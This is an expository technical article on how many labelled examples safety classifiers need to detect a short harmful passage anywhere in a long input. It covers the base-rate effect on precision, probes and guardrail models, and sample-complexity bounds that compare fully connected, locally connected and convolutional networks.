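# Inductive biases and sample efficiency of safety classifiers that detect rare patterns anywhere in the input

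## The detection problem and the terms needed to describe it

A safety classifier is a learned model that labels an input to an AI system, or an output from it, as harmful or harmless. Suppose a classifier receives a 32,000-word document. Almost all of it is harmless encyclopedia text, but forty words somewhere in it are a request for working attack code. Those forty words are the target pattern, the short piece of the input that determines the label. The classifier has to detect them wherever they appear.

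Researchers build test inputs of this kind. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) inserts a labelled passage into filtered Wikipedia text at five positions, from beginning to end, and varies the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts harmful hacking requests before, after or inside long stretches of program code. Researchers need both mathematics and experiments to work out how many labelled examples a classifier needs to learn this task, and which features of its design reduce that number.

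### Three senses of "rare"

Harmful content can be rare among a classifier's inputs. Prevalence is the share of inputs that contain the target pattern. When prevalence is low, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms.

The pattern can also be rare within the input that contains it. Chen and colleagues measure this as the "needle share", the number of words in the harmful passage divided by the number in the whole input. In the example it is 40 out of 32,000, or 0.125%. The risk here is that the classifier misses a harmful document, because its decision has to rest on those 40 words while the other 31,960 make the document look harmless.

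The developer may also have few harmful examples to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, train spam detectors on one to ten positive examples and 1,750 negative ones, as a stand-in for a future in which developers have seen a model misbehave only a few times. With so few positives, many rules fit the data, including accidental ones, such as flagging any mention of a bank if all three harmful requests happened to mention one. The paper's test sets are half positive, so the pattern is rare only in training, and the results don't directly measure the effect of prevalence.

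Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, draw a similar distinction with the example of a tumour scan. A lesion can appear in different places and take up little of the image, and few scans contain one. It can also be faint. Similarly, in text, a request for attack code is harder to spot when it is phrased as routine maintenance than when it is blunt, even if the two are equally long and equally common. In their mathematical model, an input is a list of L vectors of random noise, and a positive input has a fixed signal vector of strength θ added to R of them. Positives make up a share π of the data. One can therefore separately vary the share of the input that contains the signal (R/L), the prevalence of positives (π), the signal strength (θ, which is low for a faint signal) and the number of training examples.

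### What low prevalence does to the flags

Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs, 100 of them harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of harmful inputs and has a false negative rate of 10%. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, meaning it flags 0.1% of harmless inputs. The filter catches 90 harmful inputs and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Under 1% of its flags are correct, and a person reviewing them would read about 111 harmless inputs for every harmful one.

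The share of flags that are correct is the precision. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a dataset of phishing websites, gives the general formula, here with R for recall, F for the false positive rate and r for prevalence:

precision = R·r / (R·r + F·(1 − r))

For a fixed classifier R and F do not move with prevalence, but precision does. The same filter gives very different results on different traffic:

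| Harmful inputs among 10 million | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90.1% |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47.4% |
| 1,000 (0.01%) | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 100 (0.001%) | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the 47.4% case for a defence against deceptive interactions and points out that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) would be the same in all such rows. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one. It is a common way to report benchmark results, but it does not reveal this problem.

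For at least half the flags to be correct, R·r must be at least F·(1 − r), so the ratio of recall to false positive rate, R/F, must be at least (1 − r)/r. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with tools that predict violent re-arrest, puts the required ratio at 99 for a prevalence of 1%. For one harmful input in 100,000, the required ratio is 99,999, and the filter above has a ratio of 900. Raising its recall to 100% would only lift precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting its false positive rate tenfold would lift precision to 8.3%.

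Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even with perfect recall, the detector needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, and he expected the security officer to stop checking the alarms.

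Some deployed filters flag very few inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of production queries during a month's trial, against 0.38% for an earlier version. These flag rates count both correct and mistaken flags. At a rate of 0.05%, the 10 million inputs above would produce 5,000 flags, of which at most 100 could be correct. How much the mistaken flags matter depends on what a flag triggers. The first stage of the same system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second, slower classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation.

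The false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs are tested. The earlier system's paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 1.50% on chemistry questions from one standard benchmark and 26.05% on those from another, GPQA, which is more technical. A precision figure therefore needs a stated prevalence and harmless inputs that resemble real traffic. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text filter, reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Stating them is good practice, but all three are far higher than one in 100,000.

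### Examples, weights and inductive bias

Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a stated error. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest n for which the expected error is at most δ. The expectation is over random draws of n training examples and any randomness in training. Sample complexity therefore depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the network.

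Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose the training set contains ten harmful documents, each with a request for attack code. One function checks for such a request anywhere in the document, while another checks only the ten positions where the requests appeared in training. Both have zero training error, but only the first will reliably detect the request in an eleventh document, where it may appear in a new position.

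Lahoti and colleagues compare three simple networks whose designs favour the "anywhere" function to different degrees. The input consists of k patches of d numbers each, or kd numbers in total. Each network has k first-layer units, one for each patch position. A unit multiplies the numbers it reads by its weights, adds up the products, and sets the result to zero if its absolute value is below a threshold. The network's output is the sum of the k units' results. To give a sense of scale, the last column of the table treats the 32,000-word document as 800 patches of 40 words, with one number per word. This is a gross simplification, since language models represent each word by a long vector.

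| Network | What each first-layer unit reads | Weights | With k = 800, d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (FCN) | the whole input, with its own kd weights | k × kd = k²d | 25,600,000 |
| Locally connected (LCN) | its own patch, with its own d weights | kd | 32,000 |
| Convolutional (CNN) | its own patch, with the same d weights as every other unit | d | 40 |

All three also learn the shared threshold, which is a single number. Moving from an FCN to an LCN adds locality, meaning that each unit reads only a small region. Moving from an LCN to a CNN adds weight sharing, so whatever the network learns about a pattern in one patch immediately applies in all the others.

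The weight counts alone do not show that the FCN needs 640,000 times as many examples as the CNN. An FCN can imitate the CNN exactly if each unit has the same 40 weights inside its own patch and zero weights elsewhere. A training procedure that imposed this pattern from the start would need as few examples as the CNN does. Lahoti and colleagues note that a proof therefore cannot show that the FCN needs more examples unless it restricts the training procedure. Such a proof must include assumptions about how training selects among the functions that the network can represent.

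The number of weights is also a poor predictor of how many labels real safety classifiers need. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained two kinds of activation probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) on up to a million labels. On a 7-billion-parameter model, one kind has 3,584 weights and the other has 100,352. The smaller probe approaches its best error with fewer labels, and the larger one overtakes it when labels are plentiful, roughly as weight counting would predict. But when the larger kind is trained to tell true statements from false ones, it needs 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and only 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model. The probe on the bigger model has more weights, because it reads more layers and longer vectors. Presumably it needs fewer labels because the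 bigger model's activations already separate true from false more cleanly, which leaves the probe less to learn.

### Invariance and equivariance

Moving a harmful request from page 3 to page 50 of a document does not change the document's label. A function f is invariant under a transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for every x, where T′ is the corresponding transformation of the outputs.

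Swapping patches 3 and 50 in the CNN also swaps the outputs of units 3 and 50, so the first layer is equivariant. The sum over all units stays the same, so the final score is invariant. After the same swap, an LCN applies different weights to the request, so the score can change unless training happens to have given both units the same weights. The CNN's invariance is broader than one might want, because it covers every reordering of the patches. Two documents with the same passages in a different order therefore get the same score.

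A training algorithm can also be equivariant, meaning that its performance has the same distribution when all training and test inputs undergo the same transformation from a given group. For example, if we shuffle the words of every document in the same way, an FCN with identically distributed initial weights, trained by gradient descent, does as well as before because it doesn't depend on which words were neighbours. A CNN would do worse because the forty words of the request would no longer share a patch.

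### From many scores to one

A detector that computes a score s(j) at each of n positions needs an aggregation rule to turn them into a single score S. Kramár and colleagues give formulas for the three basic rules, which in simplified form are:

- mean: S = [s(1) + … + s(n)] / n
- maximum: S = the largest of s(1), …, s(n)
- attention-weighted mean: S = a(1)·s(1) + … + a(n)·s(n), with a(j) = exp(u(j)) / [exp(u(1)) + … + exp(u(n))]

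In the last rule, u(j) is a second learned score that sets how much position j counts. The weights a(j) are positive and add up to one. If all the u(j) are equal, the rule reduces to the plain mean, which Barnfield and colleagues use as a baseline. If one u(j) is far above the rest, the result depends almost entirely on position j.

If each of the forty harmful words scores 10 and each of the other 31,960 scores 0, the maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.0125. The mean shrinks with every harmless word added, which is called dilution. The attention-weighted mean is 1.57 if u is higher by 5 on the harmful words than on the others, and 9.65 if it is higher by 10. Scoring every harmless word 0 makes the maximum look better than it would in practice, because real scores on harmless words fluctuate and the highest of them tends to rise as the input gets longer.

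Some detectors, such as those of Tyagi and Heimersheim, combine the activation vectors from all positions into one vector before scoring it. Aggregating before scoring gives the same result as aggregating afterwards for a mean with a linear score, but not for a maximum. Tyagi and Heimersheim also try a rule that uses only the last position.

### Guardrail models, activation probes and reward models

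A guardrail model is a safety classifier that is itself a language model and reads the text separately from the model it protects. Developers either fine-tune one on labelled examples or give a general-purpose model written instructions. Kramár and colleagues do the latter for comparison. A guardrail model needs only text, so it can protect any model, but it has to process everything a second time. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this could double the cost of the service if the guardrail model is about as capable as the model it protects.

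An activation probe takes as input the vectors that the monitored model already computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so, as Wu and Wei note, each new model requires a new probe.

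A reward model scores an answer, and developers use the score to train a language model or to choose among its candidate answers. A reward model's mistakes have a different effect from a filter's. If it gives a high score to a long answer with one harmful passage, training on that score makes the language model more likely to produce such answers.

None of these is strictly an FCN, LCN or CNN. A linear probe resembles a CNN in that it applies the same weights at every position, but it is only nominally local because the language model has already mixed earlier text into each token's activations. The vector at the last word of the document may therefore contain information about a request made 30,000 words earlier.

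## Why a fully connected network needs more examples than a convolutional one

A filter with 40 weights has fewer unknowns than a unit with 32,000, so it should need fewer examples. *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional Neural Network?* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) quantifies the difference for a very simple CNN. A filter of m weights moves along an input of D numbers, and the network outputs the sum of the filter's responses at all positions. The true labels come from a network of this form plus random noise, and the learner picks the filter with the smallest squared error on the training set. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the noise level, its prediction error after n examples is about √(m/n), so reaching an error of ε takes about m/ε² examples. An ordinary linear predictor, with one weight for each input number, needs about D/ε². With m = 40 and D = 32,000,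 the linear predictor needs 800 times as many examples.

Du and colleagues also let the network learn a separate output weight for each of r positions. It then needs about (m + r)/ε² examples, provided the filter moves by a constant fraction of its width at each step. For 800 patches of 40 numbers, this is about 840/ε² examples, roughly 38 times fewer than for the linear predictor. They also prove that no method can learn either CNN with substantially fewer examples.

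None of this shows that a fully connected network needs more examples on the same task. Li, Zhang and Arora point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) that the D/ε² figure is for learning arbitrary linear functions, and a CNN can compute only some of these. When the true function is convolutional, a learner with D weights might need far fewer examples, because an FCN can imitate a CNN if nothing restricts its training.

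Upper bounds can also fail to reflect a real difference. In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019) studied bounds on the gap between a network's training error and its test error. These bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and grow with the network's spectral complexity, which depends mainly on how far each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. For convolutional layers, they derived a bound that grows with the width and number of the filters but not with the size of the image. They got the same bound, up to logarithmic factors, for locally connected layers, which also use small filters but don't share weights across positions, so the bound is lower for small filters but not for weight sharing.

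They also trained a CNN on 10,000 photographs, and again on a set of the same size in which half the photographs were shifted copies of the other half. At equal spectral complexity, the gap between training and test error was smaller on the second set, so spectral complexity does not capture this difference. The bounds are also too loose, by several orders of magnitude, to guarantee anything about trained networks.

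### Rotating the inputs

Proving a gap requires a lower bound on the number of examples an FCN needs, and therefore an assumption about how FCNs are trained. A suitable assumption comes from Ng (2004), who considered learners whose predictions stay the same when all training and test inputs undergo the same rotation. He described tasks on which such learners need on the order of D more examples than logistic regression with a penalty that favours sparse weights.

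A rotation mixes the input numbers while preserving lengths and angles. In two dimensions, one rotation turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂). A rotation of the 32,000-word document would typically blend every word into every position, so there would no longer be forty neighbouring words to look for. Li and colleagues prove that an FCN of any depth and width, trained by gradient descent, would still learn from these blends exactly as well as from the original documents. With R for the rotation, the proof goes as follows.

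1. A first-layer unit computes the product w·x of its weights and the input. If weights and input both rotate, the result is the same, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. All later layers then receive the same numbers as before.
2. Training preserves this match. In linear regression, one step of gradient descent changes w to w − η·Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where η is the step size. The numbers in brackets don't change when w and the inputs rotate together. The correction is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it rotates with them. If the weights start at Rw instead of w, they therefore remain the rotated copy of the original weights after every step. The same holds for each first-layer unit of a deep network.
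3. The starting weights have no preferred direction. If they are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, Rw is exactly as likely a start as w.

The training algorithm is therefore equivariant under rotations, which from here on include reflections. This also holds with momentum, a changing step size or a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The first step of the argument fails for a CNN, because rotating the weights of a unit that takes 40 numbers as input generally produces a unit that takes all 32,000, and the resulting network is not a CNN.

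Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. Each input has a single non-zero number, either +1 or −1, at a random one of D positions, and the label is its sign. A rotation-equivariant learner's predictions can depend only on the inner products between the test input and the training inputs. If the learner has seen fewer than D/2 examples, then at least half the time the test input's position is new, and all these products are zero whether the number is +1 or −1. The learner can then only guess, so its overall error is at least 1/4. A CNN that applies one shared weight at every position needs only one example to learn the weight's correct sign.

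### Counting the rotated tasks

If a rotation-equivariant learner can learn a task from n examples, it can also learn every rotated version of that task from n examples. Suppose there are M such versions, and any two disagree on a substantial share of inputs. Each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so the learner needs at least about log₂ M labels to identify the right version, which gives the lower bound on n.

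The main task of Li and colleagues has D independent Gaussian numbers as its input. The label says which half of the input has the larger sum of squares:

label = sign of [(x₁² + … + x² at position D/2) − (the same sum over the second half)]

Rotating the input turns this function into many others, including every function that multiplies the first half of the input, number by number, with a rotated copy of the second half and takes the sign of the sum. A rotation of D/2 numbers has about D²/8 free angles, so the logarithm of the number of clearly different functions is of order D². An FCN trained by gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization therefore needs at least order D² examples to get below some fixed error. For D = 32,000, there are about 128 million free angles. The lower bound is proportional to that number, but Li and colleagues do not work out the constant.

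The number of examples a CNN needs does not depend on D. The CNN in the proof squares each input number, multiplies it by one shared weight and adds up the results within each half of the input. It then only has to learn two output weights and an offset. To reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order of (1/ε)·(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples, and gradient descent on the output layer is enough to find a solution.

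In a variant with real-valued labels, the bounds on the number of examples have explicit constants. The target is a weighted sum of the squares of the D inputs, with unknown weights. A rotation-equivariant learner needs roughly D²/2 examples, while a CNN needs at most D. For D = 100 and a relative squared error of 10%, the rotation-equivariant learner needs over 4,500 examples and the CNN at most 100.

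Ng's version of the argument supports a weaker comparison between architectures. His labels were linear threshold functions, whose rotated versions give a bound of only order D. More importantly, his method finds a separate hard task for each training algorithm. An FCN can be trained with endlessly many combinations of step sizes, penalties and momentum, and a task that is hard under one combination might be easy under another. Li and colleagues avoid this by using Gaussian inputs, whose distribution doesn't change under rotation. All the rotated tasks then have the same input distribution and differ only in their labels, so the single task above is hard for every rotation-equivariant algorithm.

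A similar task used 32-by-32 colour images, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. CNNs with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat FCNs with thousands of hidden units, both on Gaussian noise and on real photographs, which the theorem does not cover.

### Which training choices escape the argument

The rotation argument fails if training treats some directions in the input space differently from others. A sparsity penalty (ℓ1) does this because it is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which can change under rotation. The weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. Drawing each starting weight uniformly from an interval also favours some directions, because the possible weights fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than towards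 its faces. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and AdaGrad scale the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's own past gradients, so their updates depend on the original coordinates.

All these choices still treat the D inputs alike, so reordering them the same way in every example makes no difference. Li and colleagues prove a separate, weaker bound for such permutation-equivariant training. The table shows which of their bounds applies to each way of training an FCN. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from part of the training set.

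| Optimiser | Starting weights of the first layer | Penalty | Harmless transformations | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | independent Gaussian | squared weights (ℓ2) or none | all rotations | order D² (two halves) |
| Newton's method | zero | none | all invertible linear maps, including rotations | order D² (two halves) |
| SGD | independent, same non-Gaussian distribution | ℓ1, ℓ2 or none | shuffles | D/10 (texture) |
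| SGD | independent Gaussian | ℓ1 | shuffles | D/10 (texture) |
| Adam or AdaGrad | independent, same distribution | ℓ1, ℓ2 or none | shuffles | D/10 (texture) |
| any | different for different positions | any | none in general | none |

The texture task used for the weaker bound is closer to the detection problem than the comparison of two halves is. The input is a strip of D black pixels with two white ones, which are either next to each other or separated by one black pixel. The classifier has to distinguish these two cases, and the pair can be anywhere on the strip.

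Suppose pixels 7 and 8 are white in a test input, and pixels 8 and 9 were black in every training example. Swapping pixels 8 and 9 leaves the training set unchanged but turns the test input into one with the opposite label. A permutation-equivariant learner is equally likely to answer "adjacent" for both inputs, so on average it is wrong half the time. D/10 training examples contain at most D/5 different white pixels, so at least three fifths of test inputs are in this situation and the error stays above 1/4. With D = 32,000, an FCN needs at least 3,200 examples to get the error down to 1/4. A CNN needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors with probability 1 − δ, or nine examples for 99%. The CNN bound assumes a learner that finds the best fit to the training set, so it may not hold for gradient descent.

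Proving an order-D² bound for Adam would require a different task or a different method of proof. If we can only shuffle the inputs, variants of the two-halves task differ only in which inputs belong to which half. There are fewer than 2^D such splits, so counting them cannot show that more than about D labels are needed.

In experiments, the gap between FCNs and CNNs remains under adaptive optimisers, which the proof does not cover. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained CNNs and FCNs of many sizes on small photographs with the adaptive optimiser RMSprop. The CNNs were more accurate at every number of weights tested. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, used Adam to train networks to add the numbers at two fixed positions in an input of 4,096 numbers,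 from 400 noiseless examples. A CNN succeeded whether the two positions were adjacent or at opposite ends of the input, while a two-layer FCN fitted the training set but failed on new inputs.

The last row of the table matters most for real safety classifiers. None of these lower bounds applies to a guardrail model fine-tuned from a pretrained language model, because its starting weights already depend on word order.

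### Locality and weight sharing on one task

A CNN differs from an FCN in two ways, and the results so far do not show how much each contributes to its sample efficiency. Wang and Wu compared both networks with an LCN, which lies between them, on one regression task. The input is again D Gaussian numbers, grouped into neighbouring pairs. They subtract the square of the second number in each pair from the square of the first, then sum these differences within each half of the input. The target is the product of the two sums, scaled by 4/D and clipped at a constant. The labels include noise of variance σ².

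| Network | Examples that suffice | Examples it needs at least | Training that the lower bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | about log² D | not given | none |
| LCN | about D | order σ²D | SGD or Adam |
| FCN | not given | order σ²D² | SGD from a Gaussian start |

The argument for the LCN is a smaller version of the rotation argument. Each first-layer unit takes one pair as input and has its own weights. If we swap the two numbers in one pair throughout the training and test data, the LCN does as well as before, because its initial weights for that pair were equally likely to be in either order. The swap flips the sign of that pair's contribution to the target. An LCN therefore has to learn D/2 signs separately, which takes order D examples. A CNN uses the same weights for every pair, so swapping the numbers in only one pair can hurt its performance, but it can apply what it learns about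 the order within one pair to all the others.

For this task, locality reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about D, and weight sharing reduces it by roughly another factor of D. Both gaps hold under SGD from a Gaussian initialisation. Under Adam, Wang and Wu prove the gap between CNN and LCN but not the one between LCN and FCN, because an FCN trained with Adam is equivariant only under shuffles. Wang and Wu's lower bounds are also proportional to the noise variance, so they vanish for noiseless labels, unlike the bounds by Li and colleagues.

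Lahoti and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that the upper bounds for the CNN and LCN assume a learner that exactly minimises the training loss plus a penalty, while the lower bounds are for SGD or Adam. A learner outside the equivariant class could need fewer examples than any learner inside it, so a fair comparison would use equivariant training on both sides. The second is that the lower bounds in both the two-halves task and the product task come from interactions between two halves of the input, whereas in a safety classifier's inputs a short pattern decides the label and the rest is irrelevant.

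### A pattern in a fixed place

The theorems of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz concern a short pattern in a string of D values, each +1 or −1. The label depends only on k consecutive values, which are in the same place in every input, but the learner does not know where they are or how they determine the label. A comparable text would be a form in which only one field affects the label.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that a two-layer CNN can learn this by gradient descent in a number of steps polynomial in D, as long as k grows no faster than log D. Their CNN starts with so many random filters that each of the 2^k possible strings of length k has some filters that respond to it alone. It also has separate output weights for every position, so learning mostly means finding output weights that pick out the right position and assign the right label to each string there. An LCN, which has separate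 random filters for every position, does just as well. Weight sharing brings no benefit here because the pattern never moves, so there is nothing to carry over from one position to another.

Locality does help, because an FCN whose starting weights have the same distribution after any shuffle of the inputs can't learn a pattern in k neighbouring inputs any more easily than one in any other k inputs. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study a hard case in which the label is the product of the k values, so flipping any one of them flips the label. They show that the expected squared size of the initial gradient for the output weights is at most proportional to the number of hidden units divided by the number of ways to choose k inputs out of D. For D = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, so unless the network is enormous, the gradient is practically zero and training doesn't get started.

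This result is about computation and gives little information about how many labelled examples either network needs. As Lahoti and colleagues note, it includes no lower bound on examples for the FCN, and it relies on the gradient being too small for a computer with finite precision to resolve. The number of examples in the guarantee for the CNN also grows quickly, roughly as the fourth power of D. Because the pattern stays in one place, the task cannot separate a CNN from an LCN. To separate them, Lahoti and colleagues use a task in which the signal can appear in any patch.

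## A signal that can appear in any patch: the separate value of locality and weight sharing

Lahoti and colleagues call their task the Dynamic Signal Distribution. Each input has k patches of d numbers. To generate an input, they pick one patch at random and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. They set the chosen patch to y·w*, where the signal w* is a fixed list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, and set all other patches to zero. They then add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every number in the input. The learner receives the noisy input and its label, but not w* or the location of the signal.

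A text version would be a document of random filler in which one passage contains either a certain pattern or its exact opposite, and the label indicates which. The FCN, LCN and CNN are the three one-layer networks from the first section. The LCN and CNN have the patch boundaries built in, while the FCN has to learn them. A network's error is the average squared difference between its output and the label, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.

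### How a threshold removes the noise

Each unit applies a soft threshold to its response z, the weighted sum of the numbers it reads:

φ(z) = ReLU(z − b) − ReLU(−z − b)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Responses between −b and b therefore become 0, and all others move towards zero by b. With b = 0.5, a response of 0.9 becomes 0.4, −1.1 becomes −0.6, and 0.3 becomes 0.

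Suppose there are 800 patches, σ is 0.1, and a CNN already has the ideal weights w*. The signal patch produces a response close to +1 or −1, and every other patch produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network added up all the responses, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 0.1 × √800, or about 2.8, and the sign of the sum would be right for only 64% of inputs. If the network first applies a threshold of 0.5 to each response, a noise response has to exceed five standard deviations to count. Fewer than one input in 2,000 contains such a response, so the sign is almost always right.

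*Local Signal Adaptivity* (Karp, Winston and colleagues, 2021) introduced this use of the threshold and proved that a CNN can learn both the weights and the threshold from examples. Its task is nearly the same, except that the signal patch has no noise and σ is log k/√k. Training starts from small random weights and b = 0. The signal patch pushes the weights towards w*, and the noise patches push back in proportion to how closely the weights already match w*. This opposing push is weak at first, so the match improves. The noise patches also push the threshold up, while the signal patch pushes it down. As long as the network misclassifies more than 1% of inputs, enough noise gets through that the upward push is stronger and the threshold rises.

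The number of examples in this proof is an unspecified power of k, which is too loose to compare architectures. Karp and colleagues instead compare the CNN with its neural tangent kernel, a linear model whose features come from the CNN's random starting weights and never change. They prove that, with a fixed number of filters and σ² = 1/d, the kernel almost always misclassifies at least 10% of inputs. Its filters cannot align with w*, so the signal does not stand out from the noise.

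They found a similar difference on images. They shrank photographs to a quarter of their area and placed them at random locations on pictures of plants. As the background went from black to full intensity, a ten-layer CNN kept 99% of its original accuracy and its kernel kept 70%. On a task with a vehicle in one corner and animals in the other three, the CNN kept 97% and the kernel 76%. Both models are convolutional, so these experiments support learned filters over fixed ones but do not test locality or weight sharing.

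### The bounds

Lahoti and colleagues separate the value of locality from that of weight sharing. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and every entry in the second column has to be multiplied by σ².

| Network | Examples, as a multiple of σ² | What the examples pay for |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | at least k²d | locating the patches (k), learning the signal separately in each (k), learning d numbers (d) |
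| LCN | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | learning the signal separately in each patch (k), learning d numbers (d) |
| CNN | at most k + d | learning d numbers (d), plus an extra k |

The factor σ²d is the usual sample requirement for estimating d numbers from noisy copies. The average of n copies of w* has a squared error of σ²d/n, so n has to be of order σ²d before the average resembles w*.

The paper's short statement of the lower bound for the LCN has k²d, but the abstract and the proof have kd. The k²d must be a misprint, since it would exceed the upper bound of k(k + d) whenever k and d are large.

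The upper bounds for the LCN and CNN contain k + d where one would expect d. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent, but suggest that a fast algorithm might really need the additional samples. The extra k reduces the gaps they can prove. Dividing the FCN's lower bound by the LCN's upper bound gives kd/(k + d), and so does dividing the LCN's lower bound by the CNN's upper bound. This ratio is always below the smaller of k and d. For 800 patches of 40 numbers it is 38, so the theorems support a 38-fold reduction in samples from locality and another from weight sharing. If the extra k is only an artefact of the analysis, each reduction is 800-fold.

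### Splitting the task by position

The lower bounds rest on equivariance, like those in the previous section, but the transformations differ between networks. An LCN trained by gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization does equally well if we rotate the numbers within each patch, using a different rotation for every patch. This is like rewriting every page of a document in its own cipher. The LCN learns equally well from the enciphered documents and the originals, so it cannot be using the fact that a harmful request looks the same on every page.

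1. After the rotations, the signal has k unrelated versions, one per patch. The task is a mixture of k subtasks, and in each of them the signal is always in the same patch. By symmetry, the expected error is the same on every subtask, so it is enough to study the one for patch 1.
2. Suppose we tell the learner which patch contains the signal in each training example, and also reveal the signal's version for every patch except the first. This cannot make the task harder, because the learner is free to ignore the information.
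3. Examples with the signal in patches 2 to k are now worthless, since the learner could generate as many of them as it likes. Only about n/k of the n examples are of any use for patch 1.
4. Estimating the d numbers of the signal in patch 1 takes order σ²d examples, so n has to be at least of order σ²kd.

For an FCN, the rotations can mix all kd numbers, so the learner also can't tell which numbers belong to which patch. Rotations preserve angles, so the k versions of the signal stay at right angles to one another. A learner that knows k − 1 of them can conclude only that the last one lies in the remaining kd − k + 1 dimensions. For k = 100 and d = 50, this leaves 4,901 dimensions to search, compared with 50 for the LCN. Each subtask then takes on the order of σ²kd examples, and the whole task takes on the order of σ²k²d.

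The FCN proof needs one more step, because a low error only guarantees that at least one unit's weights point slightly towards the signal. To get a good estimate of the signal, Lahoti and colleagues imagine running the learner on many separate batches. After each run, they use one new example to find a unit that responds to the signal, and they add up the weights of these units. The parts that point elsewhere have random directions and mostly cancel, so the sum is a good estimate. If an FCN could learn from too few examples, this procedure would estimate the signal from fewer examples than information theory allows.

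### Learning the signal in two steps

For the upper bounds, Lahoti and colleagues analyse a training procedure with only two steps of gradient descent. Each step uses half the data, and the threshold follows a preset schedule. After each step they rescale the weights to length 1.

The weights start near zero and the threshold starts at zero, so the network's first outputs are also close to zero. The first step then gives each LCN unit roughly the average of y·x over the training set, where x is the content of its patch. The signal is in that patch in one example out of k, and multiplying by y makes its sign positive every time. The average is therefore w*/k plus noise of length about σ√(d/n). With n = σ²k(k + d), the ratio of signal to noise is

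(1/k) / (σ√(d/n)) = √((k + d)/(kd))

For k = 100 and d = 50 this is 0.17, so the weights point only slightly towards the signal. But if σ is small enough, the unit already responds more strongly to the signal than to most of the noise, and the threshold can remove those weaker responses.

In the second step, each unit therefore learns mainly from the n/k examples that have the signal in that unit's patch. Averaging these examples gives w* at full strength, with noise of length about σ√(dk/n) = √(d/(k + d)), or 0.58 in the example, so the weights now point mostly towards the signal.

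The CNN takes the same two steps with n = σ²(k + d) examples, k times fewer than the LCN. Its filter sums the contributions from all k patches, so each example adds the signal once, along with noise from k patches. The signal-to-noise ratio after the first step is again 0.17. In the second step, all n examples train the same filter, whereas the LCN divides its examples among k filters.

Each version of the procedure is equivariant under the transformations appropriate to its network. Unlike Wang and Wu's bounds, the upper and lower bounds here therefore apply to the same kind of training.

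### What the numbers mean

The next table evaluates the bounds at d = 50, again without constants and logarithms. In the first two columns of numbers, σ stays at 1 while k doubles. In the last two, σ² = 1/k, so the noise falls as the input gets longer.

| Network | k = 100, σ = 1 | k = 200, σ = 1 | k = 100, σ² = 1/k | k = 200, σ² = 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, at least | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
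| LCN, between | 5,000 and 15,000 | 10,000 and 50,000 | 50 and 150 | 50 and 250 |
| CNN, at most | 150 | 250 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

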